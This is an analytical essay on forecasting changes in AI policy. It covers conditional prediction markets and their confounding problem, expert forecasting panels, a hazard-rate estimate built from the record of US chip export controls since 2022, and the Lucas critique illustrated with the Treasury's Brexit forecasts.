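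Policy reversals are especially easy to miss. If a set has one scenario with restrictions and one without, neither describes a ban that lasts three weeks. GO-Science partly allows for this by noting that the real future could move from one of its scenarios to another, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

A forecaster who assigns probabilities to scenarios can reserve some for policies outside the set. The earlier milestone has an 80% chance under present rules and a 40% chance under tighter ones. If these two scenarios have probabilities of 50% and 35%, they contribute 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.54. The remaining 15% covers all other policies, under which the milestone's chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the unconditional forecast is between 54% and 69%. If a decision would be the same anywhere in that range, the missing scenarios don't matter for it. Otherwise, the forecaster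 has a reason to look for more of them.

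## Asking forecasters and markets about the policy and its effect

AI policy has too short a history to estimate the scenario weights in the last example (50%, 35% and 15%) from past cases. One alternative is to ask people who follow the politics closely. They can take into account signals that appear in no data series, such as a leaked draft of an order or a change in a president's tone. They can also estimate what effect a policy would have.

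Pooled forecasts have repeatedly beaten the judgement of single experts, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*. Part of the reason is arithmetic. With errors measured as squares,

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people put the chance of a new law at 20%, 40% and 60%, and it doesn't pass. Their squared errors average 0.187. Averaging their forecasts first reduces the squared error to 0.16, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone makes.

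### The record in politics and economics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. About the top 2% of its participants became known as superforecasters, and most stayed accurate from one year to the next. But most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year, and the accuracy of Tetlock's earlier experts had fallen close to chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

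Economists have done badly at predicting recessions, which are the closest thing in their field to a regime switch. Every quarter, the panel of the Survey of Professional Forecasters estimates how likely US output is to fall in that quarter and each of the next four. Rudebusch and Williams (2009) found in *Forecasting Recessions* that the panel had essentially no ability to predict recessions a few quarters ahead, even though the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates gave useful warning. The panel has also given false alarms. In late 2022 it gave almost even odds that output would fall in the following quarter, but output grew.

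### Paired questions and refunded bets

To learn about a policy's effect, a forecasting platform can ask how likely a milestone is if a law passes and how likely it is if the law doesn't. Only one of these conditional questions will be resolved, depending on whether the law passes.

Traders can answer the same questions by betting. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments choose policies this way, a system he calls futarchy. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson derives the conditional probability from the prices of two contracts. Suppose one contract costs 25 cents and pays $1 if a ban passes, and another costs 14 cents and pays $1 if the ban passes and the milestone is reached. The implied probability of the milestone given a ban is then 0.14/0.25 = 56%.

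More commonly, the market sells a single contract and refunds everyone if the condition isn't met. A trader who buys at 56 cents gets $1 if the ban passes and the milestone arrives, nothing if the ban passes and the milestone doesn't arrive, and 56 cents back if there is no ban.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the prediction market Manifold, points out that refunds make these markets less attractive to traders. Suppose the price is 50 cents when it should be 56. If there is a 25% chance of a ban, and trades are refunded otherwise, a buyer expects to gain 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 cents. The same 50 cents would earn 2 cents in a year in a savings account at 4%, so traders have little reason to correct the price.

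Traders may also manipulate the prices if officials act on them. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) identifies this as a problem with decision markets in general. A company that opposes a ban could bet heavily that a ban would do harm. If the government believes the resulting price and drops the ban, the company gets its money back.

### When a ban predicts faster progress

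Conditional forecasts have a deeper problem that remains even if every forecaster is honest and well informed. Suppose AI might make a frightening jump in capability, and that a jump would make a ban on frontier development much more likely. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Chance of this case | Chance of a ban | Milestone without a ban | Milestone with a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
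| Jump | 30% | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| No jump | 70% | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The ban lowers the chance of the milestone by 20 points in both cases. Its overall probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The correct conditional forecasts are

P(M | ban) = (0.18 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.2) / 0.25 = 56%

P(M | no ban) = (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.4) / 0.75 = 48%

The chance that a jump came first is 72% if there is a ban and 16% if there is none. Accurate forecasters should therefore give the milestone a higher probability if there is a ban, even though the ban itself makes the milestone less likely.

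To find the effect of the ban, imagine that a government imposes it regardless of whether there has been a jump. Statisticians write this as do(ban):

P(M | do(ban)) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%

P(M | do(no ban)) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%

The sum over policy paths should use the 56% and 48%, which gives 0.25 × 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 50%. A government deciding whether to impose a ban needs the 35% and 55%, which a market that refunds bets doesn't provide.

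The jump is a confounder, a common cause of the ban and the milestone. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, made this point about futarchy in general. A decision can also reveal what the people making it know or intend. Dynomight gives an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), in which a company chair may secretly hate the chief executive. Firing the executive might in itself be good for the share price, but it would also suggest that the chair is hostile and may do further damage. Likewise, an order to withdraw an AI model might suggest that officials have seen alarming test results.

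### Can the market be fixed?

Dynomight and Hanson disagree about how serious this is. Dynomight imagined a market on two coins, in which the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Coin A is slightly better, but traders should pay more for B if they may learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes, because its price will rise and their bets will pay if it always lands heads, and they will get a refund if it always lands tails. When a Manifold user ran this market, the price of B rose to 90%.

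Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can solve the problem as long as the market cancels bets when the price is too low. A trader whose bet is cancelled gets the same refund whatever would have happened otherwise, so the trader's beliefs about those cases can't affect the bid.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices would mislead, but he attributes this to new information that arrives after traders set the price and before anyone decides. He would hold a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends announcing the time of the decision and letting insiders trade. In the ban example, once everyone knows there has been a jump, the two prices will be 70% and 90%, and the gap will be the true effect. Dynomight's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that traders are still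 unsure whether their bets will stand.

Hanson's remedy could work for a company board that is about to vote. It is much less useful for AI policy, where people want to know now what a ban next year would do, and where governments are unlikely to let officials trade on secret test results.

Choosing at random would also break the link between the decision and its causes. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a rule that gives every option some chance of selection and adjusts the payouts so that traders have the same incentives as if every market were certain to settle. If an option has a 5% chance, for example, bets on it pay 20 times as much when it is chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision maker must then sometimes take an action that looks worse. Hanson suggests a more limited version, in which about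 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead are rejected at random. That should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates for adopting one could still be biased. It also seems unlikely that a government would decide on an AI ban by lottery.

The most practical remedy for AI forecasts is to ask about the common cause as well. Forecasters would estimate the chance of a jump and the four milestone probabilities in the table, and anyone could then calculate the 35% and 55%. This works only if the questions cover every important common cause, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no factor, so ten factors produce 1,024.

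AI systems could answer that many questions, though no human panel would. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, by August 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They were significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts told Alexander that they probably still trail top superforecasters on those. The institute is testing causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an AI law.

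### What panels have said about AI policy

In spring 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop on reducing AI risk. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, and five or six answered a typical question. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked the experts which developments might lead to each. Teams of forecasters and experts then made paired forecasts. The table gives some of the medians.

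| Forecast | Condition | If not | If so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US limits on training compute by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 10% | 30% |
| AI agents improve their own software | Rules restrict how programs can call AI models | 90% | 67% |
| More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | Limits on compute | 51% | 68% |

The forecasts in the first row show how confounding arises. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20%, news of compute limits should raise the probability that one had already happened from 20% to 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 43%. The threshold for a catastrophe was also low, since a public statement of concern by a senior official of a major power was enough to meet it.

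Metaculus treated the drop from 90% to 67% as the effect of the restrictions, and concluded that making them more likely could be a high-impact intervention. The participants gave the restrictions only a 7% chance by 2027. If they assumed that alarming AI agents would prompt the restrictions, the 67% also reflects that bad news, and the restrictions would help by more than the 23-point gap. If they imagined someone imposing the restrictions without any such trigger, the gap is an estimate of the restrictions' causal effect. Question writers should tell forecasters which scenario to assume.

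Panels can also estimate the likelihood of policies that scenario writers omit, such as the government takeover missing from *AI 2040*. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government will build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold.

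The largest regular exercise is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The June order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public.

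If each date means the end of the year, these answers imply a hazard rate of about 11% a year until the end of 2028, 20% for the next two years and 17% after that. The rate may stop rising, even though AI will presumably keep getting more alarming, because reaching 2030 without restricting a release would be a sign that governments are reluctant to do so. A Markov-switching model could use these rates in place of historical data, which AI policy lacks.

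Some survey questions have no event to settle them, and their answers are easy to misunderstand. FRI corrected the report on its first surveys, *Introducing LEAP*, because a 23% figure for rapid progress was the expected share of panellists who would choose that scenario, not its probability.

### Who should forecast what

The panel has been too cautious about AI itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Superforecasters also gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics this year, and it has since solved one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,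 found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months.

People who forecast AI progress well tend to be weaker at forecasting politics, while generalists tend to have the opposite weakness. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo, and concluded that its technical claims held up but most of its political ones didn't. So it makes sense to ask generalists about the policy and technical forecasters about AI progress.

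Macroscopic Ventures, a funder, asked forecasters from the Swift Centre how long governments or companies might deliberately delay TED-AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters gave a 19% chance to a delay of a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar added their distribution of delays, which averages about eight months, to the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown forecasts. This made the median dates seven to nine months later.

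The panel was sharply split. Four forecasters put the chance of at least a month's delay from government orders at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect powerful AI soonest, which would leave governments little time to act. Rapid progress might also frighten governments into acting faster, but Oscar expects the shortage of time to matter more. If so, forecasters should adjust the early part of a no-slowdown forecast less than the later part, though Oscar's calculation treats a delay as equally likely on every timeline.

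## Can changes in AI policy be foreseen?

The five approaches require different amounts of foresight about policy. Asking forecasters and markets is worthwhile only if people who follow the politics can predict policy changes better than a fixed rate would. A Markov-switching model with constant probabilities requires only that the rate of policy change be fairly steady. Scenario writers have to anticipate the kind of policy, but not its date or its odds. Break detection and no-slowdown forecasts don't require any foresight about policy.

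The best evidence so far comes from US export controls on AI chips, which the government has changed many times since 2022.

### Chip export rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules. The table lists the main changes.

| Announced | Change | Warning | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022 | First broad limits on selling AI chips to China | Five weeks | Extended in 2023, partly relaxed in 2026 |
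| 17 October 2023 | Limits extended to chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Nearly four months | Partly relaxed in 2026 |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | About a month of hints | Abandoned after four months |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence needed to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Widely expected, then reported as shelved | Reversed after 96 days |
| 8 December 2025 | Sales of the more powerful H200 to China allowed | 36 days from announcement to rule | No reversal so far |
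| 15 November 2026 | Licence needed to supply chips to data centres that give Chinese companies substantial remote access | Four days from announcement to effect | Too early to tell |

The public learned of the first controls in stages. On 31 August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it by letter to stop selling two of its best chips to China. Such letters take effect quickly but bind only the companies that receive them. On 12 September, *Biden to hit China with broader curbs* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022) reported that the Commerce Department planned to turn the letters into general rules the following month, which it did. But that same day, Karaahmetovic (2022) quoted a Morgan Stanley analyst who thought a further large impact was unlikely.

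Readers of the trade press had even better warning in 2023. Days before the extension, Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* described its main technical change: chips would no longer be exempt just because they exchanged data slowly with other chips. The article also reported that the government would not yet restrict access through cloud services, but would ask for comments on the risk. Readers could have guessed from this what the 2026 rule would cover three years early, but not when it would come.

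The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers and required licences for chip sales to most countries. The Trump administration abandoned it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of it only in November 2026. For 18 months, the rule remained law but officials declined to enforce it, so a forecaster who tracked only the legal text would have been wrong about which restrictions were enforced.

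Policy on Nvidia's H20 chip was harder to follow. People in the chip industry widely expected a restriction, but on 9 April 2025 *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House had dropped the idea. The government told Nvidia the same day that it needed a licence, as the company later disclosed (Nvidia, 2025). In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue from the sales.

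Share prices give a rough measure of surprise. Nvidia's shares fell 6.6% in after-hours trading on news of the 2022 letters, according to Nellis and Lee (2022), in *U.S. officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips*. They fell 6% when the H20 restriction became public, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If traders had given the restriction a probability p, and it lowers the company's value by a fraction D, then

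fall on the news = (1 − p) × D

A 6% fall in price could mean that the restriction reduced value by 6% and nobody expected it, or that it reduced value by 12% and traders had given it a 50% chance. Traders had not fully expected either restriction, but the size of the fall doesn't show how likely they thought it was.

### Turning the record into a hazard rate

A policy switch here means an official act that adds, widens, relaxes or withdraws a US export restriction for at least one whole country or territory. The restriction must cover AI chips or the memory, equipment or software used to make them. Drafts and leaks don't count, nor does adding named companies to a blacklist. The H20 restriction counts because it covered all of China. Each switch dates from its first official announcement. The count starts the day after the October 2022 controls, because including the event that opens the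 record would inflate the rate.

Up to 5 December 2026, this gives 12 switches in 50 months. Five are the later rows of the table. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the other seven:

- the extension of the controls to Macau in January 2023
- a scheme for approved data centres abroad in October 2024
- controls on advanced memory and chipmaking equipment in December 2024
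- the abandonment of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025
- a licence requirement for chip-design software in the same month
- the removal of that requirement in July 2025
- the reversal on the H20, also in July.

With n switches in a period T, a common estimate of the hazard rate is

λ = (n + 0.5) / T

The added 0.5 comes from a standard Bayesian prior and keeps the estimate above zero when no switch has happened yet. Under the same prior, the 95% range runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with shape n + 0.5 and rate T. For chip rules, λ is 12.5/50 = 0.25 a month, or an average of one switch every four months.

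| What counts as a switch | Switches | Monthly rate (95% range) | Chance of at least one in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any chip export rule | 12 | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.41) | 95% |
| Any export rule on chips or AI models | 14 | 0.29 (0.16 to 0.46) | 97% |
| Only chip rules that tighten | 7 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.27) | 83% |
| Any rule that binds US frontier training | 0 | 0.01 (0.00001 to 0.05) | 11% |

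The second row adds the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and its withdrawal. The last row covers any law or order that caps the computing power an American company may use to train a model or requires permission to train one. No such law or order has existed. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report their largest training runs, but a company could report a run and continue it.

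The yearly probability is 95% or 11%, depending on the definition, and the lower figure depends almost entirely on the added 0.5. Across the 95% range for the monthly rate, the yearly chance of a binding limit on training varies from about 0.01% to 45%. Forecasters on Metaculus gave restrictions on computing capacity in the US about a 40% chance before 2050, or roughly 2% a year. The formula's 11% is about five times that, and four years without such a rule is too short a period to show which estimate is better.

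The rate of general limits on AI training can't be estimated from the higher rate of chip restrictions, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict a chip by sending a letter, whereas a general limit would probably need an act of Congress. The chance of such a limit is also likely to change over time. More capable models may make governments more willing to act, but Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI training as chips spread and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability.

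### Clusters and reversals

Even for chip rules, a constant rate fits poorly. There were two switches in 2023, two in 2024, seven in 2025 and one so far in 2026. If 12 switches fell at random across four years, the yearly counts would be at least this uneven about 7% of the time. That is only moderate evidence of clustering, but clustering is to be expected because a restriction that the government soon reverses produces two switches close together.

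Reversals have been common lately. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the government announced four restrictions that count as tightening here: the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 licence, the licence for chip-design software and the order against Anthropic. None lasted more than about four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also suspended a broader rule, on affiliates of blacklisted companies, about six weeks after issuing it.

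The four restrictions and the first three weeks of the November 2026 rule add up to 9.5 months in which a reversal was possible. With four reversals, the same formula gives a rate of 4.5/9.5 = 0.47 a month, at which a new restriction would have an even chance of lasting six weeks. But the government has not withdrawn any of the three restrictions it added between January 2023 and December 2024, although it has relaxed some of the thresholds. Like those older restrictions, the November 2026 rule closes a gap in existing controls, but it comes from the administration that reversed the newer ones, so how long it is likely to last depends on which group a forecaster compares it with.

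Experts disagree about whether changes in AI policy follow a pattern. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, considers the long-term trend towards tighter controls clear, "albeit in fits and starts". Jennifer Lind, a political scientist whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about the revenue-sharing deal, attributed the administration's choices to "political whim". Both could be right, because the direction of policy over several years may be easier to forecast than the next decision.

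Rhodium Group, a research firm, made a forecast of the first kind in 2023. It took the extension as a signal that the government would eventually restrict any chip designed to avoid the rules. The government restricted the H20, Nvidia's next such chip, about 18 months later, but reversed the restriction within 100 days and then allowed sales of a better chip.

### Which signals to watch

Elections are the easiest signal because their dates are known years ahead. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration each made major changes to chip controls in their final months. The second Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of taking office. A forecaster could reasonably use a higher hazard rate from late 2028 to the middle of 2029, around the next change of president.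 The direction of policy change is less certain, since the second Trump administration restricted the H20 chip only five weeks before it dropped the broader rule.

Even an official draft rule can be withdrawn before it takes effect. According to Freifeld, a notice on a government website on 26 February 2026 said that other agencies were reviewing a new rule on AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for exports to anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March.

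Talks with China seem to have delayed restrictions in 2025. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Bureau held back export controls during that year's tariff negotiations. The Bureau also lifted the licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. But talks don't always delay restrictions. The Biden administration told Beijing about the 2023 extension in advance and went ahead with it while trying to improve relations. The remote-access rule came out in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a meeting in Shenzhen that month at which Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI.

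The timing of that rule probably owed more to a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after reports about personal conduct and about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a data centre company. Megaspeed is under suspicion of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. (Nvidia reinstated Huang a week after the announcement.)

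The Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without the usual notice and comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Officials are unlikely to have written it in a few days, so the scandal probably affected the date more than the content. Someone watching only the Commerce Department might also have missed the preparations, because the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

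Bills have been a better guide to what a rule will cover than to how it will be adopted. A bill to control remote access to chips was before Congress by September 2025, but the administration imposed its own rule 14 months later under powers it already had. None of the 12 switches required a new law.

This is a reason for caution about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, so its passage would be the first switch in the last row of the table. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Introducing a bill shows that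 some legislators want a policy, but committee approval or support from leaders of both parties should raise a forecaster's odds much more.

### Do jumps in capability provoke new rules?

A few abrupt policy changes seem to have followed jumps in capability. Brookings presents the H20 restriction as a response to Chinese companies rushing to buy the chip to run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) connects the June 2026 order with Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Users lost access without warning, but anyone who had read about those results in April had reason to expect some government reaction.

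Advances in capability can also loosen policy. When the administration reversed the H20 restriction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). By this reasoning, better Chinese chips lead to looser American export controls. A forecasting model in which the chance of a policy switch depends on capability therefore needs at least two measures of capability, since progress in American AI models and in Chinese chips may have opposite effects.

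Most of the other switches have no obvious link to a jump in capability. The first controls came out almost two months before ChatGPT, the 2023 extension targeted Nvidia's redesigned chips, and the change on design software was part of a trade bargain. Reports attribute only three of the 14 switches on chips and models to advances in capability, and one of those three loosened the rules. This gives little support for assuming that faster progress will bring tighter export rules. Rules on training might respond more strongly to progress, but there are none to examine.

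### How well have forecasters done?

Forecasting platforms have scored few questions on chip rules, and the low probabilities they gave look accurate at first:

- On the 2023 extension, the final crowd forecast in Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) was 10%, and the question resolved No.
- On Metaculus, the forecasters who answered will_aldred (2024), in *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, gave a restriction before 2025 a 1% chance, and none came.
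- The final forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* gave new controls between May and December 2025 a 5% chance, and this question also resolved No.

But these results are weak evidence of whether forecasters can foresee a switch. Answering 0% every time would have scored better on all three. The questions' wording also excluded real changes. The government announced the 2023 extension more than three weeks before Good Judgment Open's deadline, but the rule took effect after the deadline. RAND's question required controls that applied to more than one country, so none of the five switches in its eight-month window qualified. These are also final forecasts, which people can adjust until the question closes, and by November 2023 they could look up when the rule would take effect.

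Betting markets add little to forecasts of AI policy. In spring 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of AI export controls on China being eased by 22 May at about 10%, according to Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?*. According to data from Struct, 385 people traded a total of about $41,000, too little for the price to be strong evidence.

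A better test would ask the same question every month, record the forecasts in advance and compare them with a constant-rate forecast. Suppose a platform asks on the first of each month whether the government will change a chip rule before the month ends. At an average of 0.25 switches a month, the constant-rate forecast is 22%. Forecasters who correctly gave a 50% chance in the riskiest quarter or so of months and 12% in the rest would have an average squared error of about 0.144, compared with 0.172 for the constant rate.

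That would be useful skill, but it would take a long time to distinguish from luck. The gap would probably not exceed twice its standard error until about 125 questions had been asked, which is more than ten years of monthly forecasts. Asking about ten different rules each month would cut this to about a year if the outcomes were independent, but it would take longer because switches cluster.

Researchers could start with the archive of the now-closed RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has 298 scored questions and shows how the crowd's forecast on each one changed over time. They could score the forecasts on government policy questions from one month, three months and a year before each deadline. If the crowd beat a forecast based on a constant rate of policy change only in the final month, its probabilities would help someone deciding whether to ship chips next week, but not someone forecasting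 AI capability for 2028.

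## Did economic forecasts hold once the new policy arrived?

A forecaster who foresees a new policy still has to estimate its effect, usually from data gathered under the old one. In AI, for example, the past link between computing power and capability might not hold if chips became scarce. Economists have argued about this problem for fifty years. Brexit and the US tariffs of April 2025 let us compare published forecasts with what followed.

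### The Lucas critique

People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a change of policy therefore changes the relationships economists have estimated from past behaviour.

Take a household that has learned that only part of a typical pay rise lasts. It spends 40% of any rise in the first year, 64% if the rise continues into the second, and 78% in the third. An economist who has watched this household for years will have an equation that fits it well. Now the government announces a permanent tax cut of $1,000 a year. The equation predicts extra spending of $400, then $640, then $784, but a household that believes the announcement will spend the whole $1,000 from the start. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Lucas.)

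In that example, the old equation is too slow but eventually comes close to the right answer. It can also get the size of an effect badly wrong. Lucas considered a tax credit that refunds part of the price of a new machine. Economists had estimated its effect as if every credit were permanent. Lucas supposed that it comes and goes at random. If there is no credit this year, one appears next year with probability q, and a credit in force continues with probability p. Switching the credit on then raises the amount of capital that firms want in proportion to

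1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

where r is the annual cost of capital and d is the share of a machine that wears out each year. Lucas used r = 0.14 and d = 0.15. If firms expect the credit to be permanent (q = 0, p = 1), the result is 0.29. If the credit is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year (q = 0.2, p = 0), the result is 1.31, so the effect is 4.5 times as large. Firms hurry to buy while the discount lasts, because their machines will be worth more once buyers have to pay full price again. Lucas expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller, since firms take time to adjust, but how long people expect a rule to last can clearly matter as much as the rule itself.

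Lucas thought models could forecast well over a few quarters because forecasters keep correcting them for recent errors, but he didn't take this as evidence that they could predict the effect of a new policy. He also thought economists could predict how people respond to a rule that everyone knows and understands. If officials act case by case, people learn the new policy only gradually, and economists can't predict their responses.

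### How much do the old relationships shift?

The Lucas critique shows that economic relationships can shift when policy changes, but not by how much. Keynesian economists tested for such shifts and doubted that they explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Sims and Zha found that only the size of the shocks changed in US monetary data, which also suggests that the shifts were small.

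A test that finds no shift after a policy change may be too weak to detect one. Jesper Lindé reported in 2001 that a standard test usually missed the shift in samples of realistic size, even in data simulated so that the Lucas critique was true.

Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas' method is open to his own critique. People will also anticipate the next rule change, as they do in Davig and Leeper's model.

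### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) sets out conditions under which data from the old regime are enough to predict a new policy rule's effects. The method imitates the new rule by combining policy surprises whose effects economists have already measured under the old rule.

Suppose a central bank sets its interest rate at 1.5 times inflation, and economists want to know how a rise in oil prices would affect inflation if the bank used 2 times inflation instead. From past data they know the following effects, in percentage points (the numbers are invented).

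| Event under the old rule | Interest rate this year, next year | Inflation this year, next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in oil prices | +3, +1.5 | +2, +1 |
| Surprise rate rise this year | +1, 0 | −0.5, 0 |
| Rate rise announced now for next year | −0.6, +1 | −0.4, −0.5 |

Let a be the amount of the surprise rise and b the amount of the announced one. The new rule has to hold in both years:

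3 + a − 0.6b = 2 × (2 − 0.5a − 0.4b)

1.5 + b = 2 × (1 − 0.5b)

The solution is a = 0.475 and b = 0.25. Inflation would then rise by 1.66 points this year and 0.88 next year, instead of 2 and 1. An economist who treated the higher rate as new and unannounced each year would get 1.75 for this year. That calculation leaves out the effect of people expecting the higher rate next year, which is the omission Lucas warned about.

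The method works if people care only about the path of interest rates they expect, not about whether a rule or a surprise produces it. It fails if the central bank knows things the public doesn't, because people then also learn from its decisions. The method also requires effects to be proportional to the size of the policy change, and it is unlikely to work for a policy that moves the economy to a new long-run state, such as a different inflation target.

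An exact answer also requires evidence on surprises at every horizon. McKay and Wolf had only two series of US interest-rate surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual. They could still imitate all but one of the five alternative rules quite accurately, the exception being a fixed interest rate.

Brexit met few of these conditions. It permanently changed Britain's trading relationships, and economists had no earlier exits to learn from. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* adds that the effect depended on future government policy and negotiations.

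### The Treasury's forecasts for the first two years

A month before the June 2016 referendum, HM Treasury (2016) published two scenarios for the two years after a vote to leave. In both, firms start adjusting at once to a future with less trade, uncertainty makes people postpone spending, and falling asset prices make things worse. The "shock" scenario assumes that uncertainty rises almost as high as it did in the recession of the early 1990s and that Britain eventually negotiates a trade deal. In the "severe shock" scenario, the rise in uncertainty is about 50% larger and there is no deal.

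The table shows the forecasts as differences from a vote to remain.

| Measure | Shock | Severe shock | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP after two years | −3.6% | −6.0% | roughly 1.7–2.5% lower by 2018 |
| Inflation after one year | +2.3 points | +2.7 points | close to the forecast |
| Unemployment | +520,000 | +820,000 | fell |
| House prices | −10% | −18% | rose |
| Sterling | −12% | −15% | close to the forecast |

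The GDP outcome is itself an estimate. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Born and co-authors compared Britain with a weighted group of other countries whose output had moved in the same way before the vote. The other verdicts broadly follow *10 years on, how accurate were the Treasury's worst-case scenarios for Brexit?*, a review by the investment platform AJ Bell, which considers the prediction of an immediate recession the Treasury's worst mistake.

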